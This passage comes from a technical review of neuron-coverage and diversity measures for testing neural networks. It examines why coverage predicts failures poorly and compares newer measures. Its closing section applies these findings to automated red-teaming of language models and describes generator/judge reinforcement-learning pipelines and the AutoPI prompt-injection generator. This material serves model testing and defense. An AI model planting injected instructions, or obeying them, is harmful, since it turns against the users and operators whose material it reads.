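| Ordinary | 26.3% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Corrupted (for example by noise) | 36.7% | 39.3% | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Retraining helped in every case, but the coverage condition did better in only one of the six comparisons, and by less than half a percentage point. The small deficits elsewhere don't show that coverage does harm. The eight detectors retrained on natural changes with a coverage condition improved on adversarial photographs by anywhere from 50.9% to 66.0%, and the comparison group had only two detectors. A three-point difference between averages could therefore easily be due to chance.

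Much of the improvement may have come from having more data. The team searched for failures using 5,000 photographs that were not in the detector's original training set, and whenever a changed photograph caused a failure, they added both versions to the training data. This would explain why the scores on ordinary photographs rose by about a quarter. Adding photographs this way may also have put the coverage condition at a disadvantage, because its extra requirement leaves fewer failures and so fewer new photographs to train on. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit from coverage, but it would probably have shown a large one.

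## Why would covering more neurons fail to find more failures?

Researchers have proposed six reasons why activating more neurons might not reveal more failures or make classifiers more robust. Four concern what the measures count, one concerns the goal of covering every neuron, and one concerns retraining to repair a network.

Showing that one of these problems occurs is easier than showing that it caused the weak correlations. To show the cause, an experiment would have to remove the problem, keep everything else the same, and check whether coverage then predicts failures better. Only the first problem in the table has been tested in roughly this way, and removing it did not help.

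| Proposed reason | What it concerns | Does the problem occur? | Does it explain the weak results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few inputs reach most of the possible coverage | What is counted | Yes, for most measures | Only for NC at very low thresholds |
| Some measures mostly count inputs | What is counted | Yes, for TKNP | Probably for TKNP, but not for NC |
| A neuron is not a unit of function | What is counted | Yes, for many neurons | Conjecture |
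| Activations vary continuously | What is counted | Yes, attacks find failures with little new coverage | Plausible, only partly tested |
| Full coverage leaves most combinations untested | The goal | Yes | Conjecture |
| Retraining changes the whole network | Repair | Yes, in some cases | Conjecture, and only for the retraining results |

### A few inputs can reach most of the coverage

Neuron coverage (NC) at a threshold of 0 is often too close to its maximum to separate good test suites from bad ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1, so at this threshold a neuron counts as active unless it has the lowest activation in its layer. Before any attack, their 100-image suites covered about 95% or more of the neurons in four of their eight networks, and 68% to 79% in the other four.

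In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) covered every neuron of LeNet-1 with only two inputs, then found many more failures. They describe the two as corner-case inputs, and they generated their tests with DeepXplore's code. Ten random images covered much less, an average of 30.5% of the neurons across three LeNets, so they can't have covered all of LeNet-1.

A more widely repeated figure is that 25 random MNIST images activate nearly every neuron in a digit classifier. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) and *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) both attribute it to Sun, Huang and colleagues, who wrote *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). But *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) reports that Sun and colleagues gave each inactive neuron a random value between 0 and 0.1. "Neuron" here probably means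 an input pixel, in which case they slightly altered the images to raise coverage. The result shows that a small suite can reach full coverage, but it doesn't show that any 25 ordinary images will.

In *DeepGini*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly coverage reaches its maximum under several criteria, using LeNet-5 and the 10,000 MNIST test images. They repeatedly picked the image that added the most coverage until no remaining image added any.

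| Criterion | Maximum coverage from the 10,000 images | Images needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0 | 100% | 1 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 84% | 22 |
| SNAC | 14% | 35 |
| NBC | 8% | 38 |
| TKNC (top 1) | 66% | 86 |
| KMNC (1,000 sections) | 63% | 8,814 |

Pei and colleagues had earlier reported that the whole MNIST test set covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. If 22 images cover every neuron that 10,000 can, more images of the same kind will add very little to that coverage, even though it seems to leave plenty of room for better tests.

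Odena and Goodfellow argued, without measuring it, that a few examples can easily exercise all of NBC. Feng and colleagues' data only partly support this. In their data, 38 images achieved all the coverage that the natural images could reach, but that was only 8% of the total. Adding adversarial images raised the maximum to 15%.

Dong and colleagues suggest that coverage may not correlate with robustness because the criteria are too easy to satisfy, though they warn that their explanations are tentative. If they are right, NC should predict failures better at thresholds where it has room to rise. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' original suites, NC averaged 22.8% at a threshold of 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. The term they added to the attacks raised NC by an average of 16% to 23% of its starting value. Yet the average correlation with wrong answers was close to zero at all three thresholds.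 Saturation therefore explains why NC at a threshold of 0 is a poor guide, but not why NC fails in general.

KMNC is further evidence of this, because it rarely stops distinguishing images but still finds failures slowly. Feng and colleagues used each criterion to rank the test images and scored the rankings from 0 (all failures last) to 1 (all failures first). A random order scores 0.5 on average. KMNC scored 0.599, and NC at a threshold of 0.75 scored 0.385. KMNC's small advantage over chance is doubtful, because NBC and SNAC scored about 0.64 even though they stop distinguishing images after at most 38 of them. Their scores probably came from the order the tied images happened to be in.

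The failures were not hard to find by other means. Feng and colleagues' own method ignores the neurons inside the network and uses only its final probabilities $p_i$ for the $N$ classes:

$$\xi = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

The score is high when the network spreads its probability evenly across classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. Ranking the images by this score achieved 0.984.

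### Some measures mostly count inputs

A measure can also fail for the opposite reason, because nearly every input adds to it. If each image contributes about the same amount, coverage depends only on the size of the suite. Two suites of 1,000 images will then score about the same, however many failures each contains.

Yan and colleagues found this problem with TKNP, which counts the different lists of most active neurons that a suite produces. As they added adversarial images, NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC and TKNC rose quickly and then leveled off, but TKNP grew almost in a straight line. It grew in nearly the same way when they added the original images instead. They conclude that TKNP is almost equivalent to counting the images.

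This measures the problem directly, but the result depends on the settings. Yan and colleagues recorded the top two neurons in each layer. When Ma and colleagues recorded only the top one, 10,000 MNIST images produced 787 different lists for LeNet-4. TKNP comes close to counting inputs when there are far more possible lists than images. For example, three layers of ten neurons allow 1,000 different lists if only the top neuron in each layer is recorded, but 91,125 if the top two are.

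KMNC has a milder version of the same problem. With 1,000 sections per neuron, 8,814 of the 10,000 images in Feng and colleagues' test added some coverage, although later images added less than earlier ones. With ten sections per neuron, KMNC leveled off in Yan and colleagues' test.

Odena and Goodfellow foresaw this difficulty when they designed TensorFuzz, a tool that randomly changes inputs and keeps those that add coverage. They considered counting every new set of activations as new coverage, but rejected the idea because most inputs would qualify and the search would have no guidance. TensorFuzz instead keeps an input only if its activations are farther than a chosen distance from those of the most similar earlier input. Choosing this distance involves the same compromise as choosing the number of sections in KMNC. If the distance is too large, coverage soon stops rising, and if it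 is too small, coverage mostly measures how many inputs have been tried.

### A neuron is not a unit of function

The original argument for neuron coverage assumed that each neuron detects its own feature. Harel-Canada and colleagues object that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They reproduce a visualization by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert of activations that mix cats, foxes and cars. If a picture of a cat activates such a neuron, the neuron counts as covered, even if no test has checked how the network uses it to recognize cars.

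Neurons also work together. Sekhon and Fleming point out that each neuron's value depends on a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. The network may represent a feature through several neurons that are also active for other reasons. Tests can then include a new feature, such as the red-nosed clown in Pei and colleagues' example, without activating any new neuron.

Researchers have observed the mixed responses, but no experiment described so far shows that they cause the weak correlations. Harel-Canada and colleagues add that neurons in deeper layers are more likely to represent one distinct feature. If mixed responses are the cause, coverage of the deeper layers should predict failures better than coverage of the earlier ones, and an experiment could test this.

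Results from newer measures are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. Yuan and colleagues treat a whole layer, rather than a neuron, as the basic unit, and a search guided by their measure found more errors than searches guided by the older criteria. But their measure also captures four properties of the distribution of the layer's activations, so the improvement may not come from the change of unit. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), other criteria now count combinations of neurons, clusters of activations or paths through several layers. These criteria show that many researchers find the objection convincing, but not that it explains the results.

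### An input can fail without covering anything new

Yan and colleagues offer their contrast between discrete program statements and continuous activations as intuition, not as a finding.

Suppose a classifier answers "car" when neuron 1 is more active than neuron 2, and "truck" otherwise. A picture of a car activates neuron 1 at 0.9 and neuron 2 at 0.6. A slightly altered copy activates them at 0.7 and 0.8, so the classifier calls it a truck. At a threshold of 0.5, the original picture had already covered both neurons, so the altered copy adds nothing to neuron coverage. Dividing each neuron's range into sections may not help, because one picture may already have reached the copy's section for neuron 1 and another its section for neuron 2.

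Even a complete record of which neurons are on and off would miss some changes. In Sun and colleagues' example of a small ReLU network, changing the two inputs from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.5) switches no neuron in the first hidden layer on or off, but lowers the activation of one neuron in the next layer from 8 to 2.7. As long as no ReLU neuron switches on or off, the network's outputs are a linear function of its inputs, but they can still change enough for the network to predict a different class.

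The best evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who modified attacks to limit changes in coverage and found that the attacks still succeeded almost every time. Li and colleagues likewise found adversarial examples throughout the regions that coverage criteria define.

Neither result shows that failures are equally common in covered and uncovered regions. If failures were twice as common in uncovered regions, coverage would be a useful guide even though covered regions contained some. Both results also concern adversarial examples, which an attack can find near almost any image. Failures on ordinary images may be distributed differently.

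Software also differs from image classifiers in degree, since a covered line of code can still contain a fault. But code usually handles similar inputs in the same way, and programmers can often reason about the exceptions. An image classifier can get a picture right and fail on a nearly identical one made by an attacker.

### Full coverage can leave most combinations untested

Harel-Canada and colleagues argue that covering every neuron would be a poor goal even if each one detected exactly one feature. They imagine a driving network with one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single image with both objects covers both neurons but tests only one of the four possible on/off patterns. It leaves out a vehicle alone, a stop sign alone, and a road with neither.

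There are $2^n$ patterns for $n$ neurons, which is 1,048,576 for 20 neurons and about 4.5 quadrillion for the 52 neurons of LeNet-1. Many of these may be impossible for any real image to produce, but NC does not distinguish a suite that tests thousands of patterns from a suite that tests one.

NC also counts a neuron as covered only when it activates. If a driving network misses a stop sign because its stop-sign neuron stays inactive, that image doesn't cover the neuron. A search for higher NC would favor images in which the network does detect the sign.

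Harel-Canada and colleagues had warned that nearly complete neuron coverage could leave most combinations of neuron activations untested, and Sekhon and Fleming found this in three LeNets. Their criterion takes three neurons at a time, two from one layer and one from the next, and checks whether the tests have produced every on/off combination for each pair among the three. With 550 generated inputs, neuron coverage averaged 98.5% across the three models, but coverage on their criterion averaged 31%. For LeNet-1 it was about 11.6%, because the most common pattern was for every neuron to be active.

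The experiment does not show that testing more combinations would reveal more failures. The networks disagreed on 483 of the 550 inputs, but the search was designed to find disagreements as well as increase coverage. Sekhon and Fleming did not compare test suites with high and low coverage of combinations.

Testing every pattern would be impractical. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that full coverage of this kind is NP-hard, which means no one knows an efficient method that works for every network. As a compromise, they proposed four criteria based on pairs of neurons or groups of neurons in neighboring layers. One of these is the Sign-Sign Coverage that Chen and colleagues later tested. On ten small digit classifiers, searches guided by the four criteria reached coverage of 87% to 100%, and 2% to 21% of the input pairs they generated contained an adversarial example.

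Sun and colleagues regard these results as promising, but the searches were also designed to keep each new input close to the original, as searches for adversarial examples usually are. In Chen and colleagues' test, suites with higher Sign-Sign Coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs. So counting some combinations was not enough to make coverage predict failures on the one network and attack they tried.

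Harel-Canada and colleagues also object that the goal leaves out other qualities of a good test suite, such as natural images and varied answers. They recommend designing test generators to achieve these qualities as well as detect failures.

### Retraining is not a local repair

The last explanation applies to the finding that retraining on high-coverage tests does not make classifiers more robust. Programmers usually fix a bug by changing a few lines, but retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for many images, so correcting its answer for one image can change its answers for others. Dong and colleagues suggest that the retrained network may differ so much from the original that it is "like a new model". They also point out that training involves a lot of randomness and has few theoretical guarantees.

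Some retraining results fit this description. When Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-20 on coverage-guided images, its accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points on new images of that kind but fell by 16.4 points on ordinary images. A software developer would call this a regression, because the repair broke something that used to work.

But retraining does not always have harmful side effects. Yan and colleagues' house-number classifiers improved on both kinds of image. Software repairs can also cause regressions, which they explicitly set aside when describing how testing improves software. Randomness is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images, Yan and colleagues trained several versions and got similar results.

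A better test would be to retrain the same network several times on the same images, then do the same with images that add more coverage. If robustness varied as much between repeated runs as between levels of coverage, randomness in training could be hiding a benefit. If repeated runs gave similar robustness and coverage still made no difference, Dong and colleagues would need another explanation. Retraining can't explain the weak correlations between the coverage of test suites and the failures they contain, because the network stayed the same in those experiments.

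## Do the negative results condemn coverage, or only the early measures?

Even if coverage does not predict failures, it might show testers what they have not tested, as Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded for ordinary software. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl suggest that measuring coverage can similarly help testers of neural networks avoid redundant tests and check that a suite spans the whole range of a system's behavior.

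*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, treats coverage as entirely separate from finding failures. A suite of only unusual cases may cause many failures and still leave most ordinary behavior untested, while a thorough suite of ordinary cases may cause none. If coverage is meant to measure thoroughness, a weak correlation with failures doesn't count against it, but testers then need other evidence that it does measure thoroughness.

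### Does an inactive neuron show what is missing?

When a line of code never runs, a programmer knows what kind of test to write. An inactive neuron is harder to act on, and Byun and colleagues ask what a tester should do about it. The number of inactive neurons can also depend on arbitrary choices in the network's design. Some networks use the sigmoid function, whose output is always above 0, so at a threshold of 0 a single input covers nearly every neuron. Others use tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1, and the same input covers far fewer. Two equally accurate networks could therefore get very different coverage from the same tests.

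Yan, Chen and colleagues found that neuron coverage (NC) rises with the number of classes in a suite, so it does detect one kind of gap. But the labels already show which classes are missing. A more useful experiment would leave out something the labels don't record, such as night scenes, and check whether coverage falls by more than it does when the same number of ordinary images is left out. None of the studies described so far did this.

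High coverage is also weak evidence that a test set is complete. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* points out that a test set may have high coverage because it shares the training set's biases. If every training photograph shows animals in daylight, more daylight photographs could activate all the neurons without testing the network on animals in the dark.

### Grouping failures into faults

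The negative studies have limits too. Most used small classifiers and adversarial images. Byun and colleagues compare testing with adversarial images to trying to break into a program, which is a different task from checking that it works in normal use. Most also counted failures rather than faults, so a suite that exposed one weakness a hundred times would have scored higher than a suite that exposed ten weaknesses once each.

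*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, addresses two of these limits by using natural images and estimating the number of faults. The study, first posted in 2021, used six combinations of a dataset and a small network. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers.

To estimate the faults in a network, the team collected every training and test image that it misclassified. They described each image by 512 features from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, plus the image's correct and predicted classes. They used UMAP to reduce these 514 numbers to fewer dimensions. Then they ran HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and sets aside isolated ones as noise. They counted each group, or cluster, as one fault. This gave between 85 and 187 faults per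 network.

The team checked the clusters by retraining two of the networks. For each of a network's ten largest clusters, they added 85% of its images to the original training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the other 15%. The original networks had, by definition, got all of these images wrong. After retraining, the first network got an average of 67% right in the cluster added to its training data and 28% right in the other clusters. The second network averaged 69% and 30%.

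These results support treating the clusters as rough groupings, but they don't prove that each cluster has a single cause. Retraining on some images usually helps with similar images, whatever made the network fail on them.

### Diversity and coverage as guides to faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted an alternative to coverage that does not require running the network under test. Their most successful measure was geometric diversity. If each row of the matrix $V$ holds the VGG-16 features of one image in the suite, then

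$$G = \det(V V^{\mathsf T})$$

$G$ is the square of the volume that the images' feature vectors span. If two images have the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which point in unrelated directions, $G$ is 1. If the second vector is (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, $G$ falls to 0.36, and if the two are identical, it is 0. $G$ is also 0 whenever a suite has more images than features, which limits the measure in practice.

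The team first confirmed that geometric diversity rises as a suite includes more classes. They then drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculated Spearman's rho between each measure and the number of faults the suites revealed. Six networks and five sizes gave 30 correlations for each measure.

| Measure | Positive and statistically significant correlations with faults |
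|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation of the image features | 10 of 30 |
| KMNC | 5 of 30 |
| TKNC | 4 of 30 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage (LSC) | 3 of 30 |
| NC | 2 of 30 |
| NBC | 2 of 30 |
| SNAC | 2 of 30 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage (DSC) | 0 of 30 |

Across the seven coverage measures, 18 of 210 correlations were positive and significant. The early measures therefore do badly even with natural images and an estimate of faults, so counting failures instead of faults can't fully explain the earlier results.

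The table makes the difference between diversity and coverage look larger than it is, though. With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, and geometric diversity was often only just above that. Its correlations on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were between 0.26 and 0.39, which Dong and colleagues would call low. On Fashion-MNIST, KMNC's correlations were significant for only two of the five suite sizes, but they averaged 0.25, against 0.29 for geometric diversity. Coverage had 18 positive and significant results in 210 tests, and chance alone would produce about 5, which suggests a weak connection with faults rather than none.

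Another concern is that the team used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to define the faults. A suite whose images are spread widely among those features might reach more clusters for that reason alone. To check this, the team clustered the whole test set for two of the networks and found that suites reaching more of these general clusters did not reveal more faults. This result is reassuring but indirect, and defining the faults with features from a different network would be a better check.

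It is also unclear how much difference it made to count faults instead of failures. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images, which the team attributes to redundant failures. But small suites contain few redundant failures. LeNet-5 misclassified about 12 of every 100 MNIST images in this study. If its 85 fault clusters were equal in size, 12 random failures would fall into about 11 of them, so the number of faults would nearly equal the number of failures. The clusters vary in size, which makes redundancy more likely, but it is still surprising that geometric diversity correlated with faults in suites of 100 and not with failures.

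### NLC: coverage without thresholds

Geometric diversity does not depend on the network being tested. Yuan and colleagues still looked inside the network, but argued that the early measures failed because they treated neurons as separate units that are either covered or not. Other researchers have tried weighting neurons by their importance or causal effect.

Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a better measure. It should treat activations as continuous, capture correlations between neurons, reflect how a layer's activations are distributed, and respond to how densely they cluster. The four practical requirements are that it can use the training data, runs as matrix operations, updates with little computation for each new input, and needs no settings. By their own assessment, their measure, neural coverage (NLC), meets all eight and no earlier one does, as expected given that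 they designed it around the list.

NLC uses the covariance matrix of each layer. The diagonal of this matrix holds each neuron's variance, which is high when its activation differs widely from one input to another. The other entries hold the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is far from zero when the two rise and fall together or in opposition. If layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons and $\Sigma^l_{ij}$ is the entry for neurons $i$ and $j$, then

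$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \left|\Sigma^l_{ij}\right|$$

For a layer of two neurons with variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3, the result is (4 + 9 + 3 + 3)/4, or 4.75. The measure has no threshold and no maximum.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether NLC responds to variety rather than quantity. They compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with suites of 10,000 or 100,000 images made by adding faint random noise to copies of only 100 test images. The table shows how much each suite raised ResNet50's coverage above the level its training data had already reached.

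| Suite | NC, threshold 0.75 | KMNC, 100 sections | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test images | 2.15 points | 8.52 points | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 2.52 points | 26.96 points | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 4.54 points | 28.37 points | 0.47 |

NC and KMNC rose more with the noisy copies than with the real test set, whereas NLC rose most with the real test set in every image classifier tested.

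NLC also rose more with adversarial images than with ordinary ones. So did SNAC, but another experiment suggests that SNAC rose because the images were altered, not because the network misclassified them. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with C&W without changing the network's answers. These images raised ResNet50's SNAC by 2.3 points, although the full set of 10,000 unaltered images had not raised it. They raised NLC by only 0.13, compared with 1.03 for the full set.

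### NLC as a guide for generating images

NLC's most impressive results come from the search described earlier, which makes random changes to images and keeps the changed images that raise coverage. The table shows how many of the kept images ResNet50 misclassified for each version of the search.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| NC | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
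| KMNC | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| SNAC | 5 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
| TKNP | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

The unguided search is a poor baseline because it had no limit on the size of changes. It also kept the first change it tried, while the guided searches could try up to 50 changes at each step.

The TKNP row offers a better comparison. At the setting used here, nearly every ImageNet picture produces a new TKNP pattern, so a search guided by TKNP accepts almost any change within the size limit, much as a random search with the same limit would. The TKNP search found 7,190 errors in 10,000 images, and the NLC search found 9,975. The NLC images were also slightly more natural by the Fréchet Inception Distance (98.9 against 101.1, where lower is better), and the wrong answers they caused covered slightly more classes (732 against 711).

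This is good evidence that an activation-based measure can guide a search toward failures. The evidence that NLC finds more distinct weaknesses is weaker, because Yuan and colleagues did not group the failures into faults.

### More tests can lower NLC

Kim and colleagues accept that this generation experiment was well designed but argue that NLC is not really a coverage measure. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also helped invent surprise coverage, one of the measures that NLC is meant to improve on.

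Their main objection is that additional tests can lower NLC. If two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and dealt with it by counting new inputs only when they raise the measure. In the example, this rule would ignore the +5 and −5 inputs. But if they came first, they would give a variance of 25, and the +10 and −10 inputs would raise it to 62.5. The same four tests therefore score 100 in one order and 62.5 in the other.

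Kim and colleagues measured the size of this effect by shuffling the standard test images 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest NLC was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%.

A 10% variation would matter to a tester choosing between two similar suites, or to a company that required a certain score before release. It is too small to explain Yuan and colleagues' main comparisons, where NLC often differed between suites by a factor of two or more. It matters less in a search, which needs only a rough signal of which images to keep.

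A separate problem is that NLC has no maximum, so testers can't tell when they have tested enough. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to raise it as far as they can. They argue that a maximum can mislead, since the CIFAR-10 training images alone bring ResNet's NC to 100% at a threshold of 0.2. They seem right that testers relying on NC could stop far too early, but testers using NLC still have no way to know when to stop.

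### What NLC adds up

Kim and colleagues also question whether NLC captures the correlations between neurons. They give two covariance matrices for a layer of three neurons:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

In the first matrix, neuron 2 is correlated with neurons 1 and 3. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 are correlated with each other and neuron 2 is independent. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC is the same for both.

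Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. This measure is close to geometric diversity, also a determinant, and it has a similar limit. The determinant of a layer's covariance matrix is 0 unless the suite has more images than the layer has neurons. They acknowledge that the determinant would not solve the problems of order and a missing maximum.

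Their finding about layers may be more important. NLC adds up the results for all layers, but the last one contributed more than 89% of the total for every network and dataset they tried. In a classifier, the last layer normally holds the scores for each class. NLC may therefore work well because it tracks how widely the network's outputs vary, not because it measures the neurons inside. That would fit with Feng and colleagues' method, which found failures using only the final probabilities. Running the search again without the last layer would show how much the others contribute.

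### Can diversity serve as the right answer?

Yuan and colleagues judged the measures by whether they ranked the real test set above the noisy copies and adversarial images above ordinary ones, as expected. Kim and colleagues reject both expectations. Adversarial images may cause more failures but cover less of a network's normal behavior, and a diverse test suite may still consist mostly of unusual cases. People and networks can also disagree about which images are different, as adversarial examples show.

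They back this up with experiments on CIFAR-10. In one, they compared the average distribution of activations for the full test set with that for noisy copies of 100 images. The difference was about 0.00006 when they picked the 100 at random and 0.011 when all 100 came from a single cluster of similar images. They conclude that noisy copies need not be less diverse than the original test set.

This counterexample is not very convincing. A random sample of 100 people can have nearly the same average height as a whole city without including its tallest or shortest residents. In the same way, 100 images can reproduce a network's average activations without containing most of the situations in the full test set.

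The other counterexample concerns images altered by an attack that leaves the network's answers unchanged. Yuan and colleagues had expected 1,000 such images to score below the full test set. Kim and colleagues created 101 faulty versions of a network, called mutants, and counted how many each suite could distinguish from the original. The ordinary test images detected 44 and the altered images 46. The difference is small, and Kim and colleagues describe altering the test set itself rather than a sample of 1,000 images, so their comparison may not have included the tenfold difference in size that Yuan and colleagues relied on. Still, the result shows that altered images can be useful tests even when the network classifies them correctly.

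The general objection holds up better than the examples. If coverage and diversity are different, a coverage measure can't be proved good by its agreement with a diversity ranking. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the measures on real or deliberately inserted faults, or comparing test suites that each contain all of the previous one plus more. In the second case, no one has to decide which suite should score higher.

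### Covering the inputs instead of the neurons

Like geometric diversity, a third group of measures does not use the network being tested, but these measures still divide a space into regions and count how many the tests reach. Byun and Rayadurgam proposed one in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), and Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl developed it further as manifold combination coverage (MCC).

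MCC relies on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and to rebuild the image from them. Each number tends to represent some feature of the images, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. MCC divides the range of each number into $k$ sections that contain equal shares of the training data. With $d$ numbers per image there are $k^d$ combinations of sections, and

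$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{\text{number of combinations that the test suite reaches}}{k^d}$$

Two features divided into ten sections each give 100 combinations. If 1,000 test images cover 60 of them, MCC is 60%. Adding images cannot lower MCC, and neither the order of the images nor retraining the classifier changes it.

MCC also makes gaps easier to act on. The autoencoder can turn an uncovered combination back into an image, so a tester can see roughly what is missing, such as a thick, slanted 7. Knowing that a neuron is inactive doesn't tell the tester what kind of image is missing.

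Byun and colleagues compared MCC with several neuron-based measures on nine networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and driving images. MCC was better for building test suites that resemble the expected mix of inputs, but those suites found slightly fewer failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues give a less favorable summary, describing MCC as similar to the neuron-based measures at revealing failures and no better for retraining. So measuring coverage without using the network does not by itself make coverage a good predictor of failures.

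The number of combinations also grows very quickly. Eight features with ten sections each give 100 million, far more than any test suite could reach. Input distribution coverage (IDC), a later measure by Dola and colleagues, avoids this by counting combinations of only some features at a time. Kim and colleagues report that IDC correlates strongly with fault detection.

According to *TEASMA* (2023), a study of how to judge whether a test set is adequate, IDC also counts only inputs that resemble the training data. That stops badly distorted pictures from raising coverage, as they can with SNAC. But it might also exclude ordinary photographs of things missing from the training data, and those are the gaps a tester would most want to find.

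## Which problems would also arise in red-teaming language models, whatever is counted?

Red-teamers who measured how much of a language model their prompts activate would face at least four of the problems that arose with image classifiers, whether they counted neurons or something else. Larger test suites would have higher coverage, simpler searches might find more failures, the prompts might be unlike anything people write, and the search might keep returning to a few topics.

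Some of the evidence comes from studies that measured activation coverage on language models. The rest is inference from image classifiers, which are much smaller and have a fixed set of possible answers.

### How coverage could enter the search

An automated red-teaming system has three main parts. A generator, usually a language model, writes prompts. The target model answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer is harmful. The judge can be a trained classifier, a set of rules or another language model. The generator uses the judge's verdicts to write better prompts.

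*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind at OpenAI. A language model first proposes many different attack goals and a way to grade success at each. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator by rewarding attacks that succeed at these goals and attacks that differ from its past attempts. The system rewards difference because earlier methods rarely produced attacks that were both varied and successful.

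Activation coverage could become part of the reward. If $h(x)$ is the judge's score for the target's answer to prompt $x$, and $\Delta C(x)$ is the coverage that the prompt adds, the generator would try to maximize

$$h(x) + \lambda\, \Delta C(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of coverage. Alternatively, a team could leave the search alone and report coverage afterward, as evidence of how thoroughly it had tested the model or as a reason to stop.

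A team that rewards its search for raising coverage needs evidence that the reward leads to failures the search would otherwise miss. Reporting coverage is worthwhile if low coverage is a sign of missed failures, which needs separate evidence. If the team did both, it would learn little from the report, because the search would have raised coverage whether or not it tested the model better.

*AutoPI* (2026) deals with a similar circularity in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. It generates attacks from a catalog of attack types, then counts how many of those types the successful attacks cover. High coverage could simply reflect how it generated the attacks, so it also measures their variety without using the catalog.

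Testers of language models must also choose how to summarize a neuron's activations across a prompt, a choice that matters less for images of a fixed size. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron has a separate activation for every token. To get one value per prompt, a tester can take the neuron's highest activation, its average activation, or its activation on the last token.

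### More prompts and longer prompts

If a neuron counts as covered whenever it is active on any token, longer prompts give it more chances. Suppose a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, independently of the other tokens. The probability that a suite of $n$ prompts with $m$ tokens each covers it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{nm}$$

The probability is about 18% for 100 prompts of 20 tokens and about 86% for 100 prompts of 200 tokens. Comparing suites with the same number of prompts is therefore not enough, because a generator could raise coverage just by writing longer prompts.

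The effect of prompt length is probably smaller in real text, where a neuron's activations on different tokens are not independent. A neuron that responds to chemistry may be active many times in one chemistry question and never in a long prompt about cooking. Averaging over tokens can reverse the effect. A neuron with an activation of 1 on one token and 0 on the others averages 0.05 over 20 tokens but 0.005 over 200, so it is less likely to cross a threshold in the longer prompt. Using only the last token gives every prompt one value per neuron, though the prompt's length may still affect that value.

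The number of prompts also affects coverage. Ren and colleagues, who averaged activations over tokens, started with 5,000 texts that a language model had classified correctly and added 5,000 adversarial versions. For Llama-2, one attack raised SNAC from 45.1% to 68.0%. Across decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots, the adversarial texts raised SNAC by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Adding 5,000 texts with similar small changes that did not alter the model's answers raised it by 21.8 points, so the increase under attack is not strong evidence that SNAC responds to errors.

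Across all criteria and model types, adversarial texts added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than harmless changes. The largest exception among the single-neuron measures was NC at a threshold of 0.75 in decoder-only models, where coverage rose by 4.1 points with adversarial texts and 1.9 with harmless changes. Chen and colleagues had found the same general problem with KMNC on images.

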